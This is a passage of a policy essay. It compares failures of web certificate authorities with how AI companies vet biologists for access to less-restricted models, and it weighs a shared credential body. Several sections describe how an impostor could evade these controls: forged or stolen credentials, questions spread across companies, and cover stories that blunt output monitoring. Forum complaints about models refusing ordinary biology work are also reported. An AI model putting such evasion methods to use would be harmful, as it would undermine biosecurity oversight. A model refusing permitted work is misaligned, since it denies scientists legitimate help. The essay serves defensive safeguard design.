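DigiNotar lost its trusted status in stages. The Dutch government withdrew its trust on 3 September, and most browser makers that had not yet done so followed. The telecoms regulator cancelled DigiNotar's registration on 14 September, and a court in Haarlem declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Hoogstraaten and colleagues date the revocation of its government and legal-signature certificates to 28 September, eight days after the bankruptcy. Most of its other public certificates lasted until 1 November. Even then, the tax administration kept some in use, after taking extra security measures and accepting what it considered a minimal risk.

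Symantec's removal was much slower, and its stages did not follow the order in which the certificates were issued. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, Chrome 65 rejected certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017. Chrome 66, due in April 2018, rejected those issued before June 2016. The certificates issued in between lasted until Chrome 70, due that October. They were safer than the older ones because Symantec had entered them in the public logs. Google applied the last stage to a small share of Chrome 70 users and extended it to everyone over several weeks, which gave the remaining website owners time to notice complaints.

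Mozilla planned to do much the same in Firefox. Firefox 58 would show a notice to web developers, Firefox 60 would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and Firefox 63 would remove Symantec's roots in October 2018, with some exceptions.

Symantec's owners did fairly well in the circumstances, because they could sell the certificate business to DigiCert. The SSL Store's *Official* (2017) reports that DigiCert paid nearly $1 billion plus a 30% share in DigiCert. The SSL Store resold Symantec's certificates, though it thought Symantec was the victim of its own mistakes. From December 2017, DigiCert would issue certificates for Symantec's customers under roots that browsers trusted. Customers would get free replacements but still had to install them. DigiNotar's parent company had no such buyer. It had paid about $13 million for DigiNotar in January 2011, and the business was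 bankrupt within nine months.

### Why the Dutch state could not just switch

DigiNotar's certificates secured government websites and also authenticated government computers to each other when they exchanged data. A person who encounters an untrusted certificate sees a warning and can try again later or telephone, but a server will usually refuse the connection, which stops whatever depended on the data.

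*Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, the Dutch justice inspectorate's review of the government's response, describes officials' actions almost hour by hour. On the night of 2 September, hours after Fox-IT gave its preliminary findings, the interior minister announced that the government no longer trusted DigiNotar and had taken over its operations.

Dutch officials took over DigiNotar just after declaring it untrustworthy because somebody had to keep the certificate systems running while customers moved to other issuers. They also feared that browser makers would reject every certificate under the Dutch state's root, including those from issuers that had done nothing wrong. They hoped to prevent this by isolating DigiNotar and taking control of it.

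Officials left each organisation to find its own new issuer. They thought organising the move centrally would create an enormous bureaucracy, and they did not want to settle arguments over who should go first. The issuers served customers in the order they applied.

Microsoft then said it planned to block all DigiNotar certificates through an automatic Windows update on Tuesday 6 September. Officials listed the services at risk, which included tax and payments, court summonses, the population register, unemployment and student benefits, and the police, and asked Microsoft to wait. The request was awkward because the government had just told the public not to trust these certificates and now wanted Windows to keep accepting them. Microsoft hesitated because it worried that it would look less trustworthy than competitors that had already acted.

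On the Monday morning, Microsoft agreed to hold back automatic installation of the update in the Netherlands for one week. But Dutch users could still install it by hand from 6 September, with a note advising those who relied on DigiNotar certificates that they might prefer not to. Microsoft withdrew from a planned joint press release because it did not want to seem to take security decisions on a government's instructions. Forstrom's post nevertheless said that the delay came "at the explicit request of the Dutch government".

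The danger this delay posed to Dutch users depended on their version of Windows. People with Vista or later had been protected since 29 August against certificates under DigiNotar's own two roots, which were the source of every false certificate that Microsoft knew of. For them, the delay mostly prolonged the risk from government certificates, where nobody had proved any forgery. Windows XP and Server 2003 did not have that protection until the new update, so Dutch users of those systems who did not install it themselves were also exposed to the known false certificates for another week. I think the delay was defensible, since the attack had been aimed at Iran and a sudden break in tax or police data would have hurt far more people in the Netherlands, but it gave organisations an extra week by leaving other people at risk.

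The move went fairly well. DigiD, the government's login service for citizens, was safe to use again by the afternoon of 6 September. Officials found no problems at the banks. Amsterdam had trouble after the optional update came out, though it was unclear whether its own users had caused this by installing it. Some municipalities had so little control over their computer systems that the government formed seven specialist teams to help them. Lawyers still had to replace about 13,000 certificates and for a time went back to exchanging documents with the courts on paper.

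### What the Dutch Safety Board found

The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar*, published in June 2012, examined how the government protected its digital communication with citizens, while others investigated the break-in itself. According to Computable's summary, the break-in had such serious consequences because public bodies had never considered that an issuer might become unreliable. Many people were surprised that these bodies could not change supplier quickly without endangering essential data traffic. Replacing all the certificates took months. The Board blamed senior managers, who knew too little about digital security to direct it and rarely discussed it.

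The government did not know what it had to replace. Dirkx found that it knew too little about the number and kinds of government certificates in use. During the crisis, officials had to work through DigiNotar's customer list and ask each department which of its services would stop. Van der Meulen's *DigiNotar* (2013) counts the lack of an effective plan for limiting the damage among the weaknesses that turned a problem into a disaster, along with poor oversight and little attention to security.

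In his reply, Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op het onderzoeksrapport van de Onderzoeksraad voor de Veiligheid* (2012), the interior minister promised a two-year task force to make senior managers take digital security seriously, and a law requiring important sectors to report breaches. The agency in charge of government certificates would commission the yearly penetration tests of issuers itself, and the telecoms regulator would visit each issuer at least once a year.

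Most of these measures make another failure less likely or help detect it sooner. They do less for a public body whose issuer has already failed. The minister stressed recovery plans but did not require anyone to keep certificates from a second issuer ready. Doing so would have cost money every year, and most organisations would never have used the spare certificates, but it would have dealt directly with the problem that had forced the government to ask Microsoft for a week's delay.

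### Are some issuers too big to remove?

Browser makers withdrew trust from Symantec, even though ENISA had worried in 2011 that browsers could not realistically reject an issuer as large as Comodo. Symantec had a large share of all certificates and accounted for 42% of the certificate checks that Firefox reported to Mozilla. Google thought this figure overstated the likely disruption, since it gave extra weight to busy websites, many of which renewed their certificates automatically. Even so, few removals could have affected more people.

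So no issuer is too big to remove if browser makers have enough time and another issuer can serve its customers. But larger issuers do seem to get more time. Google first proposed rejecting Symantec's certificates in stages, starting within months with the longest-lived and ending with those valid for more than nine months. A later version set August 2017 as the date for rejecting certificates issued before June 2016. Mozilla suggested 1 December. Google eventually chose 17 April 2018. Markham (2017) reported that decision in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* and asked whether Firefox should act sooner.

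Google had several reasons for going slowly. Sudden removal makes website owners buy from the first issuer they can find. In the meantime, their visitors see many security warnings and learn to click past them. If only one browser rejects the certificates, people tend to blame the browser. Some owners also needed Symantec because older devices recognised few other authorities. Google thought an October 2017 date gave too little notice, and it wanted to avoid the end of the year, when many companies forbid changes to their systems.

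Alex Gaynor, replying to Markham, didn't accept the argument about the holidays. He argued that a company that could not change its certificates in December could change them in November, and that one that could not do it in four months had more serious problems. He also thought authorities should not profit from prolonging the process. Because Symantec had not been required to log the oldest certificates, nobody outside the company could say how many of them were bad.

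Jonathan Rudenberg pointed out that Symantec had not hurried to warn its customers, even when the proposed date was August. He inferred that replacing the certificates would not be very hard. Symantec may instead have expected the date to slip, as it did, which would support Gaynor's point about rewarding delay.

J.C. Jones also wanted to move faster, but thought Firefox should wait for Chrome. Chrome had more users, and they would be exposed until April whatever Firefox did. If Firefox moved first, Mozilla would have to spend more than five months explaining why some websites worked in Chrome but not in Firefox. The first reason is weaker, since an earlier date would have protected Firefox's users regardless of what happened to Chrome's. Another contributor suggested a compromise in which Firefox would remove the padlock in December but keep connecting until April. That would have put pressure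 on website owners without breaking their sites, though it would have done little for users who never look at the padlock.

David Ross, who also wanted an early date, recalled the abrupt end of DigiNotar and said that "the world did not end." Jakob Bohm answered that removing DigiNotar was much less risky because it served only one country. DigiNotar's removal was less abrupt than Ross remembered, because the Netherlands got an extra week and some certificates lasted until November or longer. And although DigiNotar was tiny, the Dutch government still found it hard to remove. Market share is therefore a poor guide to how much an issuer's customers will suffer. It matters more whether they know where they use its certificates and can get new ones elsewhere.

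On balance, a phased removal was right for Symantec because there was no sign of an attacker. The extra months for the oldest certificates are harder to defend, because website owners had known since March 2017 that a removal like this was coming. Google did reserve the right to bring the dates forward if it learned of new risks.

None of this would have helped if an intruder had controlled Symantec's signing servers, as one controlled DigiNotar's. Browser makers would then have had to choose between breaking a large part of the web within days and leaving everyone exposed for months. No case so far has involved the takeover of an issuer that large, so it is still unclear whether an issuer can be too big to remove quickly.

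### Cutoffs and shorter lifetimes

More recent removals have mostly avoided that choice by refusing only new certificates. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established authority, because of repeated compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Google eventually set the cutoff at 11 November 2024. In May 2025 it announced the same for Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary, with a cutoff of 31 July. Chrome uses the timestamps in the public logs, so an issuer could not evade the cutoff by backdating a certificate. Certificates logged by the cutoff keep working until they expire.

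As with Symantec, these cases involved poor conduct rather than a known break-in, so there was less reason to hurry. The burden on customers was also modest, because they would eventually have had to replace their certificates anyway and only had to switch issuers when they did.

The shorter certificate lifetimes that began in March 2026 make cutoffs take effect faster. Google's first proposal for Symantec would have limited the company's new certificates to 279 days, so that all its customers could move within nine months if browsers had to take further action. The CA/Browser Forum now limits new certificates from every authority to 200 days. If a browser refused an issuer's new certificates today, those already issued under this limit would expire within 200 days. The limit planned for 2029 would shorten that to 47 days.

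Customers will also have less time to find another issuer after a cutoff, and may have only days if their 47-day certificate is about to expire. Switching is easy if software renews the certificate and can be pointed at a different authority, but much harder for an organisation that still installs certificates by hand.

The Forum's limits apply only to website certificates. Many of the certificates that Dutch lawyers had to replace in 2011 presumably identified people. Software cannot renew that kind of certificate by checking that the applicant controls a domain name. A new issuer has to verify each person's identity or trust the checks made by the issuer that failed.

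## How vetting a scientist differs from certifying a website

Software can confirm that an applicant controls a domain, but not that she is a biologist or wants to make a vaccine. AI companies that give biologists access therefore rely on documents, contracts and their own judgement.

### How the companies admit biologists now

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research lets approved organisations use its general-purpose models for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms. An applicant needs a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. OpenAI also asks the organisation to confirm that it guards against insider threats, for example by reviewing who has access and naming someone to handle such threats. An organisation that suspects misuse or unauthorised access must tell OpenAI within 24 hours, and OpenAI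 can suspend access at its discretion.

GPT-Rosalind is a separate family of OpenAI models for life sciences research. OpenAI launched it in April 2026 for selected customers, including Amgen and Moderna, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). In June it extended the offer to eligible organisations worldwide, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two current levels of access. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. Research includes the newest model and requires a further review. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly, presumably because Research organisations have passed that further review.

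Once OpenAI has approved an organisation, that organisation's administrators add users by typing in email addresses or uploading a list, then switch the model on for that group. In a university lab on OpenAI's academic plan, the lab's leader controls access. OpenAI seems to leave much of the checking of individuals to its customers, as Comodo and Symantec left checks to their partners. But an administrator can admit people only to their own organisation's workspace, whereas Comodo's reseller could order a certificate for any website in the world.

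Anyone can use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Biologists get access to Mythos 5.1 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. The programme had enrolled its first participants by late August 2026. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only a set of US organisations had access.

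Proving that one is a scientist is not enough to get access to every model. Anthropic offers labs 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions and verifies that each applicant leads research at an academic or nonprofit institution. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, biologists and chemists who pass that check still get only the company's Opus models, because the Fable models block professional biology questions.

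Google has published less about how it vets biologists. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 model predicts protein structures. Carter and Butchello note that anyone can use a version of it online, while people who show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Checking for a noncommercial affiliation protects Google's business but reveals little about whether a person is dangerous.

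None of these approvals carries over to another company. A scientist with access to GPT-Rosalind has to apply separately to Anthropic, and OpenAI warns that even within one university, an approval does not extend to every department or lab. The US government's role in Anthropic's programme might become the basis for shared vetting, but the programme now serves only Anthropic.

### Proposals and prototypes

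In Carter and Butchello's framework, the checks depend on both how hazardous a tool is and how a scientist gets access to it. Their example of the highest risk level is a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data. To download such a model, a scientist would need a specific project, which the developer might confirm with a colleague who knows about it. To use it over the internet, she would need only a good reason. The developer would confirm her identity with a video call or an official document, and look for evidence that she belongs to the scientific community, such as publications. These checks can be looser because the developer keeps the model and can monitor how people use it.

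Feldman and colleagues would have the scientist's home institution do most of the checking. They argue that software cannot reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so a company should ask instead whether it trusts the person who designed it. Universities already vet the people they hire, and many have committees that review experiments for biosafety. A university could also sponsor an independent researcher and take responsibility for her conduct. If a university kept vouching for people who misused the tools, all its staff could lose access.

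The closest existing equivalent of a website certificate is the exemption certificate used by SecureDNA, which screens synthetic DNA orders for hazardous sequences. It lets a biosafety officer approve a researcher in advance for particular orders, as Srinivasan (2026) describes in *Locus*. Each exemption covers only specific sequences. Such narrow approval would be hard to copy for an AI model, because a biosafety officer can list the sequences a vaccine project needs but not the questions its scientists will ask.

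A credential that works at several companies exists only as a prototype. Chew built one at a hackathon in April and describes it in *Know Your Researcher Bio* (2026). A human reviewer examines the scientist's application and approves her for certain uses. The issuer then signs a credential tied to a key that she holds. When she presents it to an AI tool, the tool sends a fresh challenge that can be answered only with her key, so a thief can't use a copied credential without the key. The tool also checks the issuer's signature, the credential's status and the approved uses, then applies its own rules and may still refuse her. It receives a pseudonym instead of her application file.

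The prototype passed all 22 verification tests, but the tests used invented people and a simulated version of the key check. Chew acknowledges that the results do not show whether the prototype would classify real applicants correctly. The tests mostly cover what happens after a reviewer has decided to trust someone. At the time, Chew knew of no public demonstration of a researcher credential that worked across AI tools and DNA suppliers.

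| Arrangement | Status | Who checks the scientist | Where the approval works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Operating | OpenAI and the customer | OpenAI |
| GPT-Rosalind | Operating | OpenAI and the customer | OpenAI |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Operating, with its first participants | Anthropic, with the US government | Anthropic |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative framework | Proposed | The tool's developer or a hosting platform | That developer or platform |
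| Vouching by home institutions | Proposed | The institution | Each company that accepts the institution |
| SecureDNA exemption certificates | Existing, for DNA orders only | A biosafety officer | SecureDNA's screening |
| Know Your Researcher Bio | Prototype | A reviewer at the issuer | Any participating company or DNA supplier |

### What a checker can find out

A domain check has a right answer, and the test is the same for a small bookshop as for a bank. But AI companies want a researcher credential to be evidence of the holder's intentions, which website certificates don't cover.

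All the checks on Carter and Butchello's list give indirect evidence of a scientist's intentions. A grant document shows that someone agreed to pay for a project, and a call to a colleague shows that the project exists. A real scientist who means harm could pass every check. Carter and Butchello concede that the decisions will ultimately depend on the good-faith judgement of whoever makes them.

Their interviewees also worried that such checks favour people at established, wealthy institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Stricter checks may therefore mostly turn away honest scientists who lack good paperwork, since a well-funded impostor can prepare it.

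Automation does not yet solve this. Srinivasan built a tool that looks up a researcher in ORCID, a public register of scientists and their publications, and compares the organisms she has published on with the one whose DNA she wants to order. In a small test, it accepted eight of ten established researchers ordering DNA from organisms they were known for studying. It flagged nine of ten orders for dangerous pathogens placed in the names of public figures outside biology. It also rated James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, a plausible customer for Ebola, because his long publication record overlapped with general biological keywords.

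This was an easy test, since the impostors had no scientific record and the real researchers were well known. Even so, the tool sent one in five of the real researchers to manual review. If that rate held for 10,000 honest applicants, staff would have to review 2,000 by hand. Srinivasan also acknowledges that someone using a real scientist's stolen credentials would pass.

Even simple facts about a person can be hard to check quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. A vetting body could have checked nationality at enrolment and recorded it in the credential. It could also record the results of other slow checks, such as calling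 a university. But a record made at enrolment cannot show whether a scientist's purpose has since changed.

### Who would notice a false credential

Google could recognise a certificate it had never ordered, and a real scientist could likewise recognise a credential that someone else had obtained in her name, if the vetting body told her about it. But if an attacker invents a scientist, there is no real person to complain.

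The institution is the next best source for checking a credential. A vetting body could regularly send each university a list of the people who hold credentials in its name, and the university could compare the list with its staff records. Feldman and colleagues' design already has some of this protection because applications go through the institution. This protection fails if the attacker controls the office that receives the list, or if the institution and the scientist are both fictitious. For an unfamiliar institution, Carter and Butchello suggest looking for a website or other public information as a basic check. But an attacker can make a website cheaply and get a valid certificate for it.

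Public logs, which exposed so much at Symantec, suit researchers less well because a public list of everyone with access to hazardous capabilities would show thieves whose accounts to steal. Chew's approach hides the scientist's name even from the AI companies. That protects honest applicants, but it could interfere with the shared exclusion lists that Feldman and colleagues want. A company that bans a pseudonym can warn the others only if the scientist uses the same pseudonym everywhere, or if the issuer can link her different ones. A private log that the issuer, the institutions and an outside auditor could search seems a better compromise.

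An attacker using a false certificate also has to show it to the victims, and in Iran one victim posted Chrome's warning about it on a public forum. Someone with a false researcher credential shows it only to the AI company, so if the company's own checks accept it, no outsider sees anything odd.

### Cutting off access after the fact

When an issuer revokes a false certificate and browsers reject it, the attacker can't intercept any more mail. He keeps the messages he has already read, but he needs a working certificate for each new victim. Revoking a researcher's credential likewise stops him from asking the AI more questions, but he keeps the answers he already has.

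How much this matters depends on the kind of help an attacker needs. If one answer removes his main obstacle, revoking his access an hour later achieves nothing. If he needs months of help to find out why an experiment keeps failing, losing access in the second week could seriously hinder him. OpenAI describes laboratory troubleshooting and experiment planning among GPT-Rosalind's main uses, which tend to involve repeated questions. The 24-hour deadline for reporting misuse would probably be soon enough for that kind of project, but it starts only when the organisation suspects misuse.

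Downloads pose a worse problem because revoking a credential doesn't disable a copy of a model that someone has already downloaded. Anyone with the model's weights can run it without the developer, remove its safeguards and pass it on. A credential that permits downloads therefore needs much stronger checks beforehand, which is why Carter and Butchello set stricter requirements for downloads.

An AI company that hosts its own model can record each credential it accepts, along with the questions and answers that follow. An intruder at the vetting body could not erase those records without also breaking into the AI company, whereas the investigators at DigiNotar had to work from logs that the intruder could alter. After a breach, the AI company could read what each suspect account had received and decide whom to warn.

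Privacy arrangements may weaken this. For business customers who want AI companies to keep no data, Anthropic is introducing a system that stores the data on infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic can still detect misuse automatically, but by default the customer does any human review, so an impostor would be reviewing its own conduct. Anthropic announced the system for its Fable models and did not say whether vetted biologists using Mythos would get it. For hazardous biology, it would be safer if the AI company kept its own records.

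### What an AI company can do that a browser can't

Browsers often accept a certificate when they cannot check its status, but an AI company can be stricter. Chew's prototype downloads a list of active credentials and refuses access if its copy is more than five minutes old and it cannot fetch a new one. Making a scientist wait an hour for a model is usually less serious than making a bank's website unreachable. With a shared body, though, one long outage would lock scientists out of every company's models at once.

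An attacker would also find it harder to block a status check than on the web, because the check passes between the AI company and the vetting body over a connection the attacker does not normally control. A company can download the whole list instead of asking about one person, so the vetting body need not learn who is logging in. This avoids the privacy problem that helped end live status checks on the web.

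A failed vetting body would also be easier to drop because few companies would rely on it. When Symantec failed, browser makers spent months preparing millions of people for the change. A handful of AI companies could agree on a response in one meeting, and each could stop accepting the body's credentials the same day without waiting for anyone to install an update.

AI companies can also refuse a harmful request from someone with a valid credential. OpenAI's special access programme for selected institutions permits more detailed answers in sensitive areas, but the company still blocks answers associated with weapons and continues to monitor use. A browser that has accepted a certificate has no comparable way to detect that a mail server belongs to an impostor.

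Feldman and colleagues would build monitoring into the access system. Software would screen the model's outputs for similarity to known pathogens and look for patterns over time that do not fit the scientist's declared work. In their example, a researcher on influenza vaccines gets outputs that resemble viral proteins, and a reviewer sees that this fits her project and lets her continue. The same outputs from someone who claimed to study mitochondrial genomes would lead to a closer investigation. A person would have to approve any decision to suspend access.

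They describe each layer as having independent value, but their example shows how one layer can undermine another. An impostor would claim to work on influenza vaccines rather than mitochondria, which would give the reviewer a ready explanation for his suspicious outputs. Monitoring is better at catching people who drift from an honest project, or who steal an account without knowing what its owner works on. To stop someone with a carefully prepared false credential, the company needs some limits that no declared purpose can lift, such as OpenAI's block on weapons-related answers.

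### What a false credential would open

An attacker with a false website certificate must also control someone's internet traffic to exploit it, whereas the holder of a false researcher credential can log in and start asking questions unless the AI company makes further checks of its own.

He gains the difference between the withheld capabilities and what anyone can already use. Anthropic's figures give some idea of the gap for scientific work in general. On a benchmark of research tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and the publicly available Opus 5 scored 29.0%. In biology, Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets, and outside laboratories found that nearly half of its designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. These tests measured useful skills, and the gap may be larger or smaller for weapons. It will shrink whenever a company makes its public models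 better at biology.

Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. After expert testing, automated evaluations and a tabletop exercise with PhD-level biologists, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, which it found more capable.

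Outsiders can't easily check that judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that it rests largely on subjective evidence. Anthropic gave outside reviewers a version of the model to assess for some other risks, but disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological ones. The objection is fair, but the model could be less dangerous than Anthropic thinks as well as more dangerous.

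There is also little evidence of actual misuse. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had found examples of use that could have served biological weapons development, and that some people were sceptical of the claim.

The most direct experiment is a randomised trial published in February 2026, in which novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Of those who could use AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who could not. The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices finish, but so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The models are also now more than a year old.

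The trial also tested novices, the people least likely to get a researcher credential. Someone who can pass as a scientist, or who breaks into a real scientist's account with a plan in mind, may well have laboratory training or colleagues with it. That person would be more like the well-resourced actors in Anthropic's warning. A more informative experiment would give some trained biologists the withheld model and others the best public one, then compare how far each group got with a harmless substitute for a dangerous project.

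## What the certificate cases predict for a shared vetting body

Someone wary of a shared vetting body could argue from the certificate cases like this:

1. A false credential works at every company that accepts the body's credentials.
2. Issuers have failed even after passing their audits.
3. A shared body would attract capable attackers.
4. A failure may go unnoticed for weeks.
5. Cutting off a failed body harms honest scientists, so the companies will hesitate.

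If all five premises are true, one failure could give a dangerous person access to several companies' withheld capabilities for weeks, and the companies might be slow to end that access. That would be a good reason to plan for a failure before the body issues its first credential. It wouldn't show that the body is a bad idea, because AI companies have to vet biologists somehow.

### What a false credential leaves locked

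One objection to the first premise is that an AI company continues to guard against misuse after a user logs in. OpenAI lists monitoring, abuse investigation and access controls among its biological safeguards. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that even a simple count of a user's queries could reveal unusual behaviour. A company can also refuse the most dangerous requests from all users, whatever their credentials.

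These safeguards matter, but vetting exists to relax some of them, so the holder of a false credential gets answers that the public can't. Each company also sees only the questions he asks it, so he could spread them across five companies without asking enough at any one to cause concern. The shared exclusion list that Feldman and colleagues propose would help only after one company had caught him. So the premise is true in a weaker form. A false credential gives the attacker access at all five companies, but what he can get from each depends on the limits that company sets.

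### Three famous failures out of how many

DigiNotar, Comodo and Symantec are famous for their failures. Browsers trusted many other authorities in the same years, and most have no known failure of that kind. Anyone who reasons from the three cases alone will overestimate how often issuers fail and how bad a typical failure is. If a single vetting body failed at the web's rough rate of 0.5% per issuer per year, it would have about a 5% chance of a serious failure in ten years (1 − 0.995^10).

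That seems right about frequency, but the known failures are a minimum, since DigiNotar's was discovered partly because the attacker targeted Google. A new organisation might also do worse than the average certificate authority. At a 2% chance of failure each year, the chance of at least one failure in ten years is 18%. But the second premise is only that a clean audit doesn't rule out a failure, and the cases of DigiNotar and Symantec's partner CrossCert show that.

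The stricter domain checks and public logs that the web has adopted since 2011 don't suit a body that has to judge people and keep the list of them private. Such a body could copy the web's better practices for protecting keys, but its checks on applicants would start out closer to Comodo's in 2011.

### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

DigiNotar was also a small company with unpatched servers, and five AI companies could afford better security. Microsoft's case is a useful test of how much that security would help.

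Microsoft's login system is an issuer of sorts. When someone signs in, it gives their software a token, a short signed statement of who they are, and Microsoft's mail service relies on the signature. In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, began signing its own tokens with a stolen Microsoft key. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an investigation by a US panel of officials and private experts, the group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

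Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It still replaced keys of this type by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them altogether after a major outage linked to the procedure. It had no automatic alert to tell staff how old the active keys were. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government accounts too.

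The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, because it had paid for more detailed logs and had written its own alarm for unusual mailbox access. The alarm had produced false positives before, but staff investigated and called Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or compromised somebody's device, and took another ten days to work out that the group was forging tokens.

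Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the group had got the key. In a September 2023 post, it gave the one it considered most probable, that the key had leaked in a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realised that it had not found any such file containing the key, but did not correct the post until March 2024. When the Cyber Safety Review Board reported later that month, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key, and no one could rule out that the group had taken other keys.

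So large, well-funded issuers can be compromised too. But the Review Board found that other big cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. After an attack in 2009, for example, Google rebuilt its login system to record credentials in a database as it issued them, wherever possible, so that it could recognise any it had not issued. Well-funded issuers can afford such protections, but their managers still have to put them ahead of new products, and the Review Board concluded that Microsoft's managers had not.

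A vetting body would be far smaller than Microsoft and do only one job, which should make it easier to protect. But Microsoft ran both the login system and the mail service. Once it had retired the stolen key, it knew that any further token signed with that key was a forgery, and it could search its own logs for victims. A vetting body would need five other companies to search their logs.

### Who would want to break in

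Capable attackers might not bother with a registry of biologists. Storm-0558 wanted diplomats' email, and the DigiNotar attacker apparently wanted to read Iranians' messages. Someone planning a biological attack might lack hacking skills or find it easier to use a model that anyone can download.

Still, a capable group could want the registry for other reasons, such as learning which scientists work on sensitive projects and where. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation. Some groups also specialise in attacking login systems, because one success opens many accounts. Google has linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to both the 2009 attack on Google's own systems and the 2011 theft of secrets from the security company RSA.

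A spy who breaks in to steal the list of names is less frightening than a bioterrorist, but he would gain the same power to issue credentials as a bioterrorist who broke in, and he could use it or pass it on. A government could also get credentials without breaking in, by setting up a front institution. Feldman and colleagues concede that well-resourced states could do this, and they claim mainly to deter lone actors. The premise is therefore plausible, but the certificate cases support it only indirectly, because none of those attackers sought anything like biological capabilities.

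### Weeks or hours

Detection times varied widely. Comodo caught its attacker within hours. Storm-0558 had access to Microsoft's mail system for about a month, possibly longer, since Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 were in public logs for a year and a half before anyone noticed.

An AI company should be at the fast end of this range, but only after somebody becomes suspicious of a user, because it can then read every question that user asks. The State Department was watching its own mailboxes and knew what normal access looked like. An AI company can't tell from its logs whether a scientist exists. The nearest equivalent to the State Department in vetting is a university, which knows who works there but can't see those logs.

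People may ignore a warning even when they receive one. Microsoft notified the owners of hacked accounts by email, text message and pop-up, and some ignored the notices because they looked like spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought an email telling him to change his password might be fraudulent, and learned from the FBI that someone had been in his account. A scientist who gets an unexpected message about "your new research credential" may reasonably suspect the same and delete it. A vetting body that relies on people to report problems would probably take weeks to discover them, but one that checks its own records every day, as Comodo did, should find them sooner.

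### Would the companies hesitate?

Browser makers took 19 months to finish withdrawing trust from Symantec's certificates. AI companies should find it easier to withdraw access, since OpenAI's terms for biologists already let it end an organisation's access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and a scientist who loses her credential can still use the public models.

For some scientists the public models are a poor substitute. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan complains that the model refused a question about acidity inside infected cells. The virologist pays for a personal account and can't apply for trusted access because the university has no institutional account. In another thread, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, the user csernab reports refusals for ordinary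 work such as debugging code. These complaints come from annoyed customers, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. But several of the users threaten to move to a competitor, and that pressure could make a company hesitate.

Feldman and colleagues also think a company may be reluctant to revoke access if its competitors might not, or if it isn't sure that anyone broke the rules. If five companies share a vetting body and drop it on the same day, they lose no customers to each other, but they may still be unsure whether anyone broke the rules. Companies would probably act quickly on a proven takeover and slowly on a report of sloppy checks, as the browser makers did.

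These premises support a forecast of how a shared body would fail, but they don't show that the companies should go on vetting separately. Carter and Butchello note that developers with little money or high staff turnover may struggle to keep up even simple checks. Separate vetting has also produced the Taiwanese virologist's problem, which a shared body could solve by checking individuals whose universities have no contract with a particular company. And a shared body might be breached less often than five separate vetting offices, as the earlier break-even calculation showed.

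### Three failures at one registry

A hypothetical registry has 20,000 scientists, 150 vouching institutions and five AI companies that accept its credentials. The average institution vouches for 133 people. Credentials last a year, and renewals are spread evenly throughout the year.

Suppose first that someone takes over the account one university uses to approve its scientists and, over six weeks, approves four people who don't exist. The vetting body is unlikely to notice, because it receives what look like normal approvals from a trusted partner. The university would notice if it received a list of its credential holders and someone outside the affected office read it. An AI company might also become suspicious of one of the four and ask the university about that person.

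The damage is limited, as at Comodo. The university would normally have approved about 15 renewals in those six weeks, so with the four false ones, 19 credentials are doubtful. The companies can suspend all 19 that day and read the requests made from each account. Fifteen honest scientists lose access until someone at the university confirms them by telephone, which might take a day or two. If nobody can tell when the takeover began, the number rises to 137. At a very large university it could be in the thousands.

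Suppose an intruder controls the body's own issuing system for a month and alters its logs. The body's staff would struggle to notice, because they would be looking at records he had edited. An AI company could notice a credential that is missing from the body's list of active ones, unless the intruder also edits the list. In that case, discovery may depend on someone noticing an odd pattern of questions, or on a scientist hearing about a credential she never requested.

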